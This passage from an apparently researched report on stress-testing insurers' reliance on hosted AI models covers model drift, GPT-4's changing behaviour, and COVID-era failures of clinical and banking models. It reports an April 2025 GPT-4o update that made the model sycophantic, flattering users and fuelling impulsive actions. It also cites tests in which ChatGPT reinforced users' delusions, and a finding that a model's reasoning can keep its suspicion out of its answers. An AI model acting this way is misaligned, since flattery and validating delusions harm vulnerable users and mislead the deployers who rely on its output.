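| Opinion-poll questions | Questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Easy programming problems | Code that ran as delivered and passed its tests | 52.0% | 10.0% |
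| Questions that need several sources | Exact matches | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct answers | 86.6% | 82.4% |

On the eighth task, visual puzzles, both models improved by about two percentage points. GPT-3.5's scores often moved in the opposite direction from GPT-4's, and GPT-3.5's score on prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

The prime-number test had 1,000 questions, half about prime numbers and half about non-prime numbers. Each prompt told GPT-4 to think step by step before answering yes or no. In March it wrote out its steps, and its replies averaged 638 characters. In June it did not follow the instruction, and its replies averaged 3.9 characters, about the length of "[No]". The instruction raised accuracy by 24.4 percentage points in March but by only 0.1 in June.

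The programming result had a different cause. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, although the prompt asked for code only, and the marks stopped the programs from running. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed their tests, compared with 52% in March. GPT-4's code had improved, but the added formatting made the model worse for anyone whose software ran its output directly.

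A model's decisions can change more than its accuracy does. On the medical exam, GPT-4's score fell by only 4.2 percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some of these went from wrong to right, so between 4.2% and 8.2% of all answers must have gone from right to wrong. Similarly, an insurer with 20 extra mistakes a day might find in a look-back that the new model missorted 30 claims a day that the old one would have sorted correctly, and correctly sorted 10 that the old one would have got wrong.

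### Changed behaviour or lost ability

The study first became famous for a much larger drop. In the first version, from July 2023, Chen and colleagues reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying primes had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in that test were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite".

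Narayanan and Kapoor then tried 500 composite numbers. They found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They thought neither version was checking whether the numbers were prime. The March version listed the possible divisors but gave an answer without doing the divisions.

Chen and colleagues' final version includes composites as well as primes, which is why it reports a fall in accuracy from 84.0% to 51.1%. Its breakdown of the June answers implies that GPT-4 got 2.4% of the primes and 99.8% of the composites right. If the March score on primes was still 97.6%, the March score on composites must have been about 70%. The update that cut GPT-4's accuracy on primes by about 95 points would then have raised its accuracy on composites by nearly 30.

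Even the March score of 84% is weak evidence that the model was doing arithmetic. About two-thirds of the composites in the range tested are even or end in 5. Someone who called those numbers composite and everything else prime would score about 84% on the whole test without doing any division. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded such easy numbers from their test, which probably explains why the March model looked so much worse there. Chen and colleagues checked eight of the March model's replies by hand and judged the reasoning mostly sound, but eight is a small sample, and at least one of the replies they printed lists divisors without dividing by any of them.

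More broadly, Narayanan and Kapoor object that readers mistook changed behaviour for lost ability. A model acquires its abilities in pre-training, which takes months and costs too much to repeat. Fine-tuning, a cheaper stage that providers repeat regularly, affects which abilities the model shows in response to a given prompt. An update can therefore suppress a skill that a different prompt would still bring out. Narayanan and Kapoor found no evidence in the study that GPT-4 had lost any abilities.

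This criticism of the headlines is fair, but, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, the distinction gives a deployer little protection. The deployer's prompts and software rely on the model's old behaviour and can fail when that behaviour changes. Suppose 980 of an insurer's 1,000 daily claims are honest, and an update makes the model slightly more likely to flag any claim as fraud. If it wrongly refers two more honest claims in every hundred to the fraud team, the insurer makes about 20 more mistakes a day, the same excess error as in the running example. Yet the model may be no worse at telling fraudulent claims from honest ones. If the insurer tests it only on confirmed frauds, its score may rise, much as GPT-4 would have seemed to improve in a test containing only composite numbers.

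### The flattering GPT-4o, April 2025

In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI fine-tunes its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, the company's reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, together with changes to memory and newer training data, had weakened the main reward signal that limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested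 alone.

The update passed its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions. It also passed an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version while others kept the old one, because those who tried it seemed to like it. But both the training and the A/B test relied partly on users' approval, and a model trained to win approval is likely to win it in a test as well. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, though several were referring to its tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable test results over these impressions and released the update.

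The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had seen that the model was behaving badly, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, compared with a month for Anthropic's routing error.

A scenario for insurers should assume slower detection than this. ChatGPT had an enormous audience, exaggerated praise is easy to notice, and OpenAI was watching the launch. If the same tendency led a claims model to accept claimants' accounts too readily, the insurer would see slightly more claims paid immediately and fewer complaints. The lack of advance warning is more useful to copy. OpenAI did not announce the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle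 updates and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

### One name tested twice, August and October 2025

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to people who show signs of delusional or conspiratorial thinking. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user. Each conversation started from one of 14 opening messages and ran for 20 exchanges. One of these messages came from a person who had slept two hours and believed that lifts were obeying their thoughts. The researchers tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, each through the website and through the API, in 56 conversations in total. Two research assistants and a GPT-5 model graded the replies for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as suggesting professional help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

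The team took its opening messages from SpiralBench, a public benchmark that had tested the same models in mid-August, shortly after GPT-5's launch. The team could therefore compare those results with its own API tests in early October, which used the same model name, gpt-5-chat-latest. Harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by roughly 10 to 1 in August, but in October helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a ratio of the same order.

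GPT-5 graded both sets of conversations for this comparison. The research assistants graded only the October set and found a less lopsided result, with average scores per reply of 5.05 for helpful behaviour and 1.95 for harmful behaviour. Fourteen opening messages are too few for precise ratios. But ChatGPT-4o's results were about the same in both months, so the reversal is probably not due to a difference in how the two teams ran the test.

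OpenAI may have made this change deliberately. The alias tracked the model used in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update on 3 October that helped the default model recognise and support people in distress. By OpenAI's own measure, the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. The timing fits, but Kirgis and colleagues date their tests only to "early October", and their measure differs from OpenAI's. OpenAI published the addendum on 27 October, 24 days after the update.

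Although this change was an improvement and a stress scenario needs a deterioration, the study shows how quickly a test result can go out of date. A deployer that approved gpt-5-chat-latest after testing it in August would have been using a very different model by October. Even an up-to-date test can mislead. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, so an API test is weak evidence of how a finished product containing the same model will behave.

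### Refusals and bias

Updates can also change which subjects a model will handle. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tracked how often several models refused to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, testing them every two weeks. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages on abortion rose from 0% to 20%. OpenAI had announced neither change.

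With about ten pages per topic, a rise from 20% to 60% means about four more refusals. GPT-4.1 also cited the text's length as the reason for about 70% of its refusals, so the subject may not always have been the cause. To check the abortion result, Dai and colleagues submitted some pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It always refused "History of abortion" and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in earlier rounds. This makes a real change likely. Dai and colleagues suggest political pressure as a possible reason but call this speculation.

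Anyone who watched only the overall refusal rate would have missed these changes, because four more refusals among 3,121 pages add about 0.13 percentage points. A health insurer could have a similar problem if its model stopped processing claims that mention abortion medication.

The evidence on bias comes mostly from comparisons between models with different names. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) examined the fictional people that five generations of OpenAI models invented. Bias linked to names, ethnicity and sexual orientation generally fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, then often rose again in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) found a similar reversal in Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators. When asked to depict people in various occupations, the SDXL version produced men in 81% of images, compared with 77% for the two earlier versions. SDXL's successor was less stereotyped.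 Neither case involved a provider secretly replacing one version with another, but a deployer whose pinned version expires has to make the same kind of switch and cannot assume that the newer model is fairer.

A common check for bias, which asks the same question in reverse and looks for contradictions, can also fail. Huang tested ten recent models on moral dilemmas and separated a preference for the word "yes" from a preference for affirmative verdicts. GPT-5.6 Luna, with its reasoning turned off, would have passed the check, yet it had the strongest preference for affirmative verdicts of any model in the study. If an insurer asks a model whether claims look suspicious, switching to one with this preference could increase referrals to the fraud team. Huang did not test insurance claims, so the size of any effect is unknown.

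### Sudden or gradual, general or narrow, accuracy or bias

A sudden fault is easier to write. OpenAI changes an alias on a known date, every insurer that uses it gets the new model, and the look-back has a clear starting point. A gradual fault could consist of several updates that each do a little damage. If five successive updates each added 0.4 percentage points to the error rate, it would rise from 4% to 6%, but an insurer that compared each version only with the previous one would never see more than four extra mistakes per 1,000 claims. No published case documents such a steady decline, so the designer should label it as an assumption. The exercise should also include test results for the original version, because participants can't measure the total loss of accuracy without them.

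The measurements support choosing a fault confined to one task. Over the same months, GPT-4 became far better at answering questions that need several sources and worse at counting happy numbers. In a realistic scenario, the provider could therefore truthfully announce that its new model scores higher on standard benchmarks, and it would cite those scores to staff who call to complain about claims. A general decline is less plausible because the provider would probably catch it in its own evaluations before release.

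The choice between an accuracy fault and a bias fault depends on what the exercise should test. A loss of accuracy tests whether insurers check enough claims to notice 20 extra mistakes a day, and a bias fault tests whether they also compare groups of claimants. A change in tone falls between the two and can combine with a product-layer fault. For example, an update could make the model too suspicious while its step-by-step reasoning keeps the suspicion out of its answers, which Kaplan found can happen in a small open model. The suspicion would then show in the answers once someone lowered the reasoning effort to save money.

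The designer will have to assume the size of a bias fault, because none of these studies measured real decisions about customers before and after an update. Of Chen and colleagues' tasks, the medical exam is the closest to professional judgement. Accuracy on it fell 4.2 points in three months, about twice the rise in errors assumed in the insurance example.

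## Choosing the fault: a changed world and an unchanged model

A hosted model can lose accuracy even if its weights, the serving layer and the insurer's instructions stay the same, because the incoming claims or the right way to handle them can change. The COVID-19 pandemic made many organisations' models less accurate in this way in 2020, and researchers measured some of the effects.

### How a fixed model falls behind

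*Covariate shift* is a change in a model's inputs while the right answer to each input stays the same. (Statisticians call an input a covariate.) Suppose an insurer's model handles 1,000 claims a day, and gets 3% of the 900 routine claims and 13% of the 100 complex ones wrong. Storms then triple the number of complex claims, while the daily total stays at 1,000.

| | Claims before | Mistakes before | Claims after | Mistakes after |
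| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine (3% wrong) | 900 | 27 | 700 | 21 |
| Complex (13% wrong) | 100 | 13 | 300 | 39 |
| All | 1,000 | 40 | 1,000 | 60 |

The overall error rate rises from 4% to 6%, the same increase as in the running example, although the model is as accurate as before on both kinds of claim.

*Concept drift* is a change in the right answer to the same input. Suppose the mix of claims stays the same, and 20 claims a day are for a type of damage that policies exclude. The model correctly sends these to an adjuster. A court then rules that insurers must cover the damage, and the insurer decides to pay such claims immediately. The model still sends them to an adjuster, so all 20 are now mistakes, and the daily total again rises from 40 to 60.

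In the usual notation, P(x) is how often each input x occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability that y is the right answer to that input. Covariate shift changes only P(x), while concept drift changes P(y|x). An insurer could notice the storm by counting complex claims, without knowing the correct answer to any of them. After the court ruling, the incoming claims look the same as before, so counting them would not reveal the change.

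### What banks reported in August 2020

*The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports the results of a voluntary Bank of England survey on how the pandemic affected banks' and insurers' use of machine learning. Seventeen UK banks, nine foreign banks with UK operations, and six insurers replied. The Bank left out the insurers' answers because six were too few to represent the sector. The 26 banks held about 88% of all UK bank assets.

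One question covered the opportunities and challenges the pandemic had created for the banks' existing applications, in areas such as funding, staffing and model performance. Answers ranged from a large negative effect to a large positive one. About 35% of the banks, or roughly nine of the 26, reported a negative effect on model performance. Bholat and colleagues thought the likely cause was large movements in the economy, such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance (lenders letting borrowers reduce or pause payments). Banks had to recalibrate their traditional models for the same reason.

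The 35% is a share of banks, not of models or decisions, so a bank with one slightly worse model counts the same as a bank with dozens of failing ones. The survey collected no error rates, so it cannot show how much accuracy fell, whether banks lost money or whether they wrongly turned customers away. Bholat and colleagues acknowledge that more research is needed to find out how much the affected models mattered.

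Self-reporting also limits the survey to problems that banks had noticed. A bank that rarely checked its models, or whose new loans had not yet gone bad, might have reported no effect. The survey is good evidence that the trouble was widespread, but it gives no figure that could be used to calculate damage. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), a short summary of the same survey, concluded that banks needed to monitor their models more continuously than one-off validation allows.

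Bholat and colleagues also warned that if many banks used the same outside provider and model, they could put the whole system at risk. Hospitals were already in a similar position.

### One sepsis model in 24 hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, from the medical-records company Epic, to score patients' risk and alert staff. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. The study used the same alert threshold for every hospital, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the data by the date of the first COVID-19 case.

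Three weeks before that first case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and the model produced 953 alerts a day, equivalent to 9% of patients. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and the model produced 1,363 alerts a day, or 21%. The percentage rose partly because the hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But if the only change had been that healthier patients stayed away, the model would have produced at most 953 alerts a day, or 14% of 6,634. The other 410 alerts a day need another explanation, such as the arrival of COVID-19 patients.

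Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. COVID-19 made many patients critically ill, so some of the additional alerts may have been correct. The study therefore shows a sudden change in a shared model's output and in the work it created, but not a rise in its error rate. Wong and colleagues add that even correct alerts might not have helped much, because many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections.

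The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it first admitted a COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many. The share of patients with alerts generally rose at larger hospitals, but results varied at smaller ones. A scenario should not assume that all deployers suffer equally, even when they share both a model and a shock.

### A cancer model that missed more patients

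The nurses in Michigan noticed that a model was producing too many alerts. A different model, which the University of Pennsylvania Health System uses to estimate the risk that an outpatient with cancer will die within 180 days, began to produce too few. If the estimate is above 10%, the system prompts the clinician to consider talking with the patient about their wishes for future care.

Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, analysed 237,336 appointments at 18 clinics in 2019 and 2020. Their main measure was the true positive rate, which is the percentage of patients who died within 180 days that the model had flagged as high-risk. Based on each patient's first appointment in each period, it fell from 58.8% before March 2020 to 42.3% between June and December. With a randomly chosen appointment instead,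 it fell less, from 71.5% to 59.8%.

The patients had changed little in age, other illnesses or overall death rate. But remote appointments had risen from almost none to 26.4%, and fewer patients were having laboratory tests. The share of appointments with no earlier test in the data rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. In the later period, the model gave patients without tests an average risk of 1.5%, compared with 14.0% for those with tests.

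Before the pandemic, a patient with no recent tests was probably someone whose doctors were not very worried, but during it, such a patient could be very sick and afraid to come in. If so, the model faced covariate shift, because more patients lacked recent tests, and concept drift, because missing tests no longer meant the same thing. Parikh and colleagues likewise suspect the drop in tests and the move to remote appointments, but they studied a single institution and could not measure every change in how ill the patients were. Risk scores began to return to normal towards the end of 2020.

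The journal version of the study, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), adds that two general measures of quality did not fall much: calibration (how closely predicted risks match what happens) and discrimination (how well a model ranks high-risk patients above low-risk ones). A hospital that checked only these could have concluded that the model was fine while it was missing many more of the patients it was meant to find.

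### Stable accuracy, less reliable warnings

A larger study found a similar gap between general measures and useful ones. The US Veterans Health Administration uses one model nationwide to estimate which veterans are likely to be hospitalized or die within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, tracked its scores for more than 5 million veterans a year and classed the highest-scoring tenth as high-risk.

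The proportion of veterans rated high-risk who went into hospital or died fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, which amounted to about 18,288 more false alarms. Yet overall accuracy, calculated from the study's yearly figures, was 89.9% in both years. Correct warnings became less common, but so did hospital admissions and deaths, and the model was right about more of the veterans who stayed well.

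The warnings probably became less reliable because the share of veterans who were admitted to hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. The model always flagged a tenth of veterans and caught about 48% of the admissions and deaths in both years, so a larger share of its warnings were wrong in the second year. Kolla and colleagues also found large changes in the model's inputs, including more use of telehealth, but removing the affected inputs and retraining the model did not reduce the drift.

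The pandemic probably does not explain all of this. More than half of the decline had already appeared in the December 2019 scores, whose outcomes came from the following 90 days, when the pandemic had barely begun in the United States. Kolla and colleagues attribute only 7,122 of the additional false alarms to the period after that. They found no significant drift from 2016 to 2018, so the model did not decline steadily from year to year.

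### Empty shelves at Instacart

Instacart is a US company whose workers collect groceries from local stores and deliver them to customers. It uses a machine-learning model to predict whether each item will be on the shelf. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that a measure of the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61%, starting in mid-March 2020. The model had learned from a time when customers bought toilet paper only occasionally, but they were suddenly emptying stores of it, along with wipes, hand sanitiser and eggs.

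The engineers took the drop in this measure as a sign that the model needed retraining. They had been training it on several weeks of data and switched to ten days at most, which gave them a smaller but more recent sample. They also updated its predictions every hour instead of every three hours. By June the measure had recovered to about 85%.

Instacart later described another remedy. Its models need many observations before they adapt to a sudden change, so the company adjusted the thresholds that decide whether customers can order an item. Raising the required probability hides some items that are in stock, but customers order fewer items that are out of stock. Engineers can do this without retraining the model, and can set different thresholds for particular stores or types of product.

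A drop of 32 percentage points is 16 times the excess error in the insurance example. But it would be a poor template for silent degradation because Instacart was unusually well placed to notice it. Shoppers mark items as found or not found while in the store, so the company can check the model's predictions within hours, and customers notice when an item doesn't arrive.

### A visible shock and a hidden fault

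The pandemic was public knowledge, so managers had good reason to ask whether a model trained on 2019 data still worked, even if they did not know how the pandemic was affecting it. No outside event accompanied the misrouting of requests to Claude in August 2025, so a deployer could learn of it only from bad output, other users or the provider.

The pandemic also affected unrelated models at the same time. The sepsis model, the cancer model, Instacart's model and the banks' models had different makers and purposes, but all of them faced unfamiliar data in 2020. Switching to a competitor's model would have helped little if the competitor had also trained it on pre-pandemic data. A provider's fault, by contrast, usually affects only that provider's models. An insurer whose requests were going to the wrong Claude servers could have sent them to OpenAI instead, if it had known about the problem.

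Recovery also differs, because a provider can reverse a bad update in a day but could not reverse the pandemic. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, a study of models that predict deaths around surgery, describes an abrupt change in the data that partly receded over several months. Planned operations fell and patients were sicker in the first wave, but the mix was almost back to normal after the second. Some changes lasted, such as fuller records of how ill patients were before surgery.

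A scenario about a shared hosted model can draw on the pandemic for evidence that models fail when conditions change and that summary measures can miss these failures. But it should not begin with a worldwide emergency, because participants would then be alert from the first day, and the exercise would reveal little about whether they can notice an unannounced fault.

### What carries over to language models

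Smaller changes in the world can pass almost unnoticed. On 1 January 2025, Germany began allowing tenants to object to the termination of a lease by email, where previously they had to object in writing with a signature. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) uses this as an example of how a language model can apply a law that is no longer in force. If the law changes after the cutoff date of the model's training data, the model can still give the old rule in a fluent and confident answer.

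Prior and colleagues compiled 312 questions about German law whose answers depend on the date of the events. Without outside help, OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 both did very badly on amendments made after their cutoffs. Newer models, including Claude 4.5 Opus, often wrongly applied current law to questions about older events. In one such question, a police officer ordered a blood sample in March 2017, five months before a new law allowed officers to do this without a judge's approval in drink-driving cases.

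Insurers could face both problems, because a claim that arrives today may concern an accident from before the rules changed. Results improved substantially when software first looked up the version of the law in force on the relevant date and gave it to the model. Ordinary web search was less dependable and often led models to apply current law to old cases. Concept drift therefore also affects language models, but deployers have a remedy that the hospitals in 2020 did not. They can put a new rule in the model's instructions on the day it takes effect, without retraining the model. But they first have to know that the rule has changed and that it matters to the model's work.

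Some of this loss is easy to see. *TiEBe* (2025) tested how well models recalled notable world events. Accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 and then dropped for 2023 to 2025, in line with the models' training cutoffs. Most models also refused to answer questions about recent events more often, which at least warns the user. An insurer that requires its model to pick one of three piles loses much of that warning.

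Covariate shift also affects current models and can make them perform better or worse, so an old test result may understate or overstate a model's current performance. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna on questions grouped by the year of the source material. On more recent material, both models were worse at predicting citations in scientific papers but better at answering questions about the news. The news questions ended in 2020, years before either model existed, so the models' training cutoffs cannot explain that trend.

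Thomas and colleagues ran 19 open models on 12 sets of dated questions to find out how quickly test results go out of date. The older a result was, the worse it predicted a model's next score, with no sudden drop at any particular age. On a separate programming benchmark, the prediction error more than doubled when the latest available result was 12 months old instead of one month old.

The same experiments suggest that changes in the data tend to affect different language models together. Using the latest month's scores instead of a long-term average made it easier to predict how well each model would do, but not which model would do best. Thomas and colleagues explain that much of the error was common to all the models, so it did not change their ranking. This part of the pandemic's pattern does seem to carry over to language models, so if new kinds of claims cause trouble for one model,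 they may well cause the same trouble for another.

People also change how they use a model. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) fine-tuned small open models on real users' requests from 2023 and 2024. They used GPT-4o to compare each model with one trained on requests that better matched the test. Models trained on older requests lost 44% of these comparisons and won 37%, with the rest tied. Models trained on requests from a different type of user, such as occasional instead of heavy users, lost about 87% and won 2%.

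The study reports an average "loss" of 73% across all its comparisons. This is the share of comparisons lost, and a model can lose many of them by a small margin, so the figure doesn't measure how far quality fell. The models were also far smaller than those most deployers buy from a large provider. For both reasons, the results are more useful for choosing the cause of the degradation than for setting its size. In these tests, a new group of users had a larger effect than a gap of a few months, so a takeover that brings an insurer many new customers would be a plausible trigger.

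Thomas and colleagues provide a better guide to the size of the fault, because their task resembles claims sorting. They fine-tuned a small Llama model to sort software vulnerabilities by root cause, using the same number of examples each time. Accuracy in the following year was 2.63 percentage points higher on average when the examples came only from the most recent year than when they came from all earlier years. Stale examples could therefore plausibly account for a rise in errors from 4% to 6%. The 16-point loss in the cancer model and the 32-point loss at Instacart are much less suitable guides, because those models depended on patterns of testing and shopping that suddenly changed.

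### Using a changed world in the scenario

A court ruling like the one in the invented example would be a realistic fault with a known start date. But it would affect every insurer bound by the ruling, whichever provider the insurer used, so it is a poor choice for an exercise about dependence on one provider. The provider could also truthfully tell insurers who complained that nothing was wrong with its model. The look-back would cover only one type of claim, so over ten days the 200 insurers would have 40,000 claims to review instead of 2,000,000.

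A changed world may be more useful as a distraction than as the fault itself. Suppose the storms triple the number of complex claims in the same week that a provider's fault adds two percentage points to the error rate on every kind of claim. The model now gets 5% of the 700 routine claims and 15% of the 300 complex ones wrong, which makes 80 mistakes a day instead of 40. The storms account for 20 of the additional mistakes and the fault for the other 20. There is no published case of such a coincidence.

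Staff could easily attribute the whole increase to the storms, which would explain only half of it. To detect the other half, they would need separate error rates for routine and complex claims. Those rates would stay at 3% and 13% if the storms were the only cause.

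## Estimating how many users of the model are hit at once

The figure of 4,000 extra mistakes a day assumes that the fault hits all 200 insurers equally. Real insurers would reach the model by different routes, use different versions and give it different instructions, and any of these differences can prevent a fault from affecting some of them. To replace the assumption with an estimate, a scenario designer needs a map of who depends on the model and how.

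### Mapping who depends on the model

A deployer, such as an insurer, can use a hosted model in three ways. It can call the provider's endpoint directly from its own software, in which case it knows the model's name and writes its own instructions. It can buy a claims product from a software vendor, which chooses the model, the version and the instructions. Or it can pick a model on a cloud platform such as Amazon's Bedrock, which sometimes runs the model on different hardware from the provider's own service.

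These routes can overlap. A vendor may call the model through a cloud platform, and an insurer may use the same model directly for customer letters and through a vendor for claims. The map therefore needs one line for each process in which the model affects decisions, even if some insurers then have several. Each line should record the route, the exact model name, whether that name is an alias or a pinned version, who writes the instructions, the task, and how many decisions a day depend on it.

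The vendor lines are the hardest to fill in. European insurers rely heavily on outside suppliers, either buying finished products or building on models trained by others, according to EIOPA (2026), the EU's insurance supervisor. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) describes a UK survey in which only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they had bought, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves. Most relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract. A firm that relies on these may not know that its claims software and its fraud software use the same model.

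The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record the same problem, raised by members of an advisory group of financial and technology companies. The members said that vendors change their products at short notice, and identified dependence on these vendors as a possible source of correlated risk. A regulator that wants to map the whole sector may learn more by questioning ten vendors than 200 insurers.

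### How concentrated the dependence is

The latest UK figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms replied. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems the firms reported, up from 33% in 2024, and 53% of the systems the firms rated as highly material, up from 35%. The regulators caution that the survey's scope and the firms taking part changed between editions.

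These percentages are shares of systems, not firms. Wraight notes that ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems, while almost half of the firms reported ten or fewer. "Third-party" also covers any AI from an outside supplier, including small products that share no model with anything else. The figures therefore show heavy reliance on suppliers, but not how many firms rely on the same ones.

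The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) asked financial companies around the world which model providers they used. OpenAI was the most common answer at 76%, followed by Google at 57% and Anthropic at 35%. Companies could name several providers, and the published counts imply that they named nearly three each on average. A fault at OpenAI could therefore reach up to three-quarters of these companies, but at many of them it would affect only some tasks.

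In the same report, contributors from the Bank for International Settlements write that five providers account for over 80% of the models respondents use. In the report's own tally across companies, vendors and regulators, the five most-named providers received only 1,162 of 1,697 mentions, or 68%. The two figures may count different things, but 68% is the better choice for a scenario designer because the report shows the counts behind it. Neither figure measures market share, because a company that sends a provider ten requests a day counts the same as one that sends ten million.

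The supply of cloud services is more concentrated than the supply of models. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024) found that the three largest cloud providers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers firms named, while the three largest model providers accounted for 44% of the model providers named. By 2026 the cloud figure had reached 79% of cloud and computing relationships, according to DIGIT. One platform can offer models from several providers, so an insurer that uses two models for safety may still reach both through the same platform.

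UK regulators have started to oversee cloud providers directly. The Treasury has designated the UK or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical to the financial system. It has not designated OpenAI or Anthropic.

US hospitals depend on shared models mainly through their software vendors. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic records system, up from 66% the year before, according to ASTP (2025), the health department's technology office. The rate was 90% among customers of the leading records vendor and 50% among customers of other vendors. The leading vendor's customers made up 1,197 of the 2,080 hospitals in the sample, so they account for roughly 70% of the hospitals that use such AI. Some of them may run models from other sources inside the vendor's system, so 70% is an upper limit on the proportion that share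 a model.

Most of that is older technology that predicts, for instance, which patients will return to hospital. Language models are less widespread. *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that 31.5% of 2,174 hospitals had generative AI in their records system in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year.

### Why a shared cause changes the risk

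A review for the FCA, reported by Insurance Journal (2026), warned that reliance on the same models could create common points of failure across the financial system. A short calculation makes the warning precise.

Let *N* be the number of deployers, and let *q* be the probability that the model gets worse for any one deployer in a given month. Let *X*ᵢ equal 1 if the model gets worse for deployer *i* that month and 0 otherwise. The number of deployers affected, *H*, is the sum of the *X*ᵢ, and its average is *Nq* whether or not the faults have a common cause.

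The spread around that average does depend on the cause. Each *X*ᵢ has variance *q*(1 − *q*). If *r* is the correlation between any two deployers, each pair has covariance *rq*(1 − *q*). The variance of a sum is the sum of the *N* variances plus the covariances of all *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs:

Var(*H*) = *Nq*(1 − *q*) + *N*(*N* − 1)*rq*(1 − *q*) = *Nq*(1 − *q*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

If 200 insurers each have a 5% chance of a fault in any month, an average of 10 will have a fault each month whatever the value of *r*, but the standard deviation rises steeply with *r*.

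| Correlation *r* | Average number affected | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent faults) | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 30.9 |
| 1 (fully shared faults) | 10 | 43.6 |

If faults are independent, more than 20 insurers would have trouble in fewer than one month in a hundred. Fully shared faults would affect all 200 insurers in five months out of 100 and none in the rest. The average would be ten insurers a month, but no month would have ten, so an insurance regulator that prepared for the average would be preparing for the wrong event.

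Even a weak correlation has a large effect because it acts on every pair of insurers, and 200 insurers form 19,900 pairs. A larger sector doesn't reduce this effect. With 2,000 insurers instead of 200, the standard deviation would fall from 1.5% of the sector to 0.5% if faults were independent, but it would stay at about 7% with a correlation of 0.1.

The formula is limited because two very different sectors can have the same average and standard deviation. Suppose the insurers in one sector form ten groups of 20, each with its own vendor, and each vendor has an independent 5% chance per month of a fault that reaches all its customers. At least one group is hit in 40% of months, but it is practically impossible for all ten to be hit in the same month. In the other sector, independent faults at individual insurers affect about nine of them in a typical month, and once in 200 months a fault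 at a common provider reaches all 200. Both sectors have an average of 10 insurers hit per month, an average correlation of 0.095 and a standard deviation of 13.8.

A severe scenario would affect 20 or 40 insurers in the first sector and 200 in the second. A designer cannot choose between these scenarios from *r* alone. Estimating *r* would also require a long record of when each deployer's quality fell, and there are few published cases. The map is more useful because it shows which deployers share a vendor, a platform or a version.

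### "Everyone at once" is an upper limit

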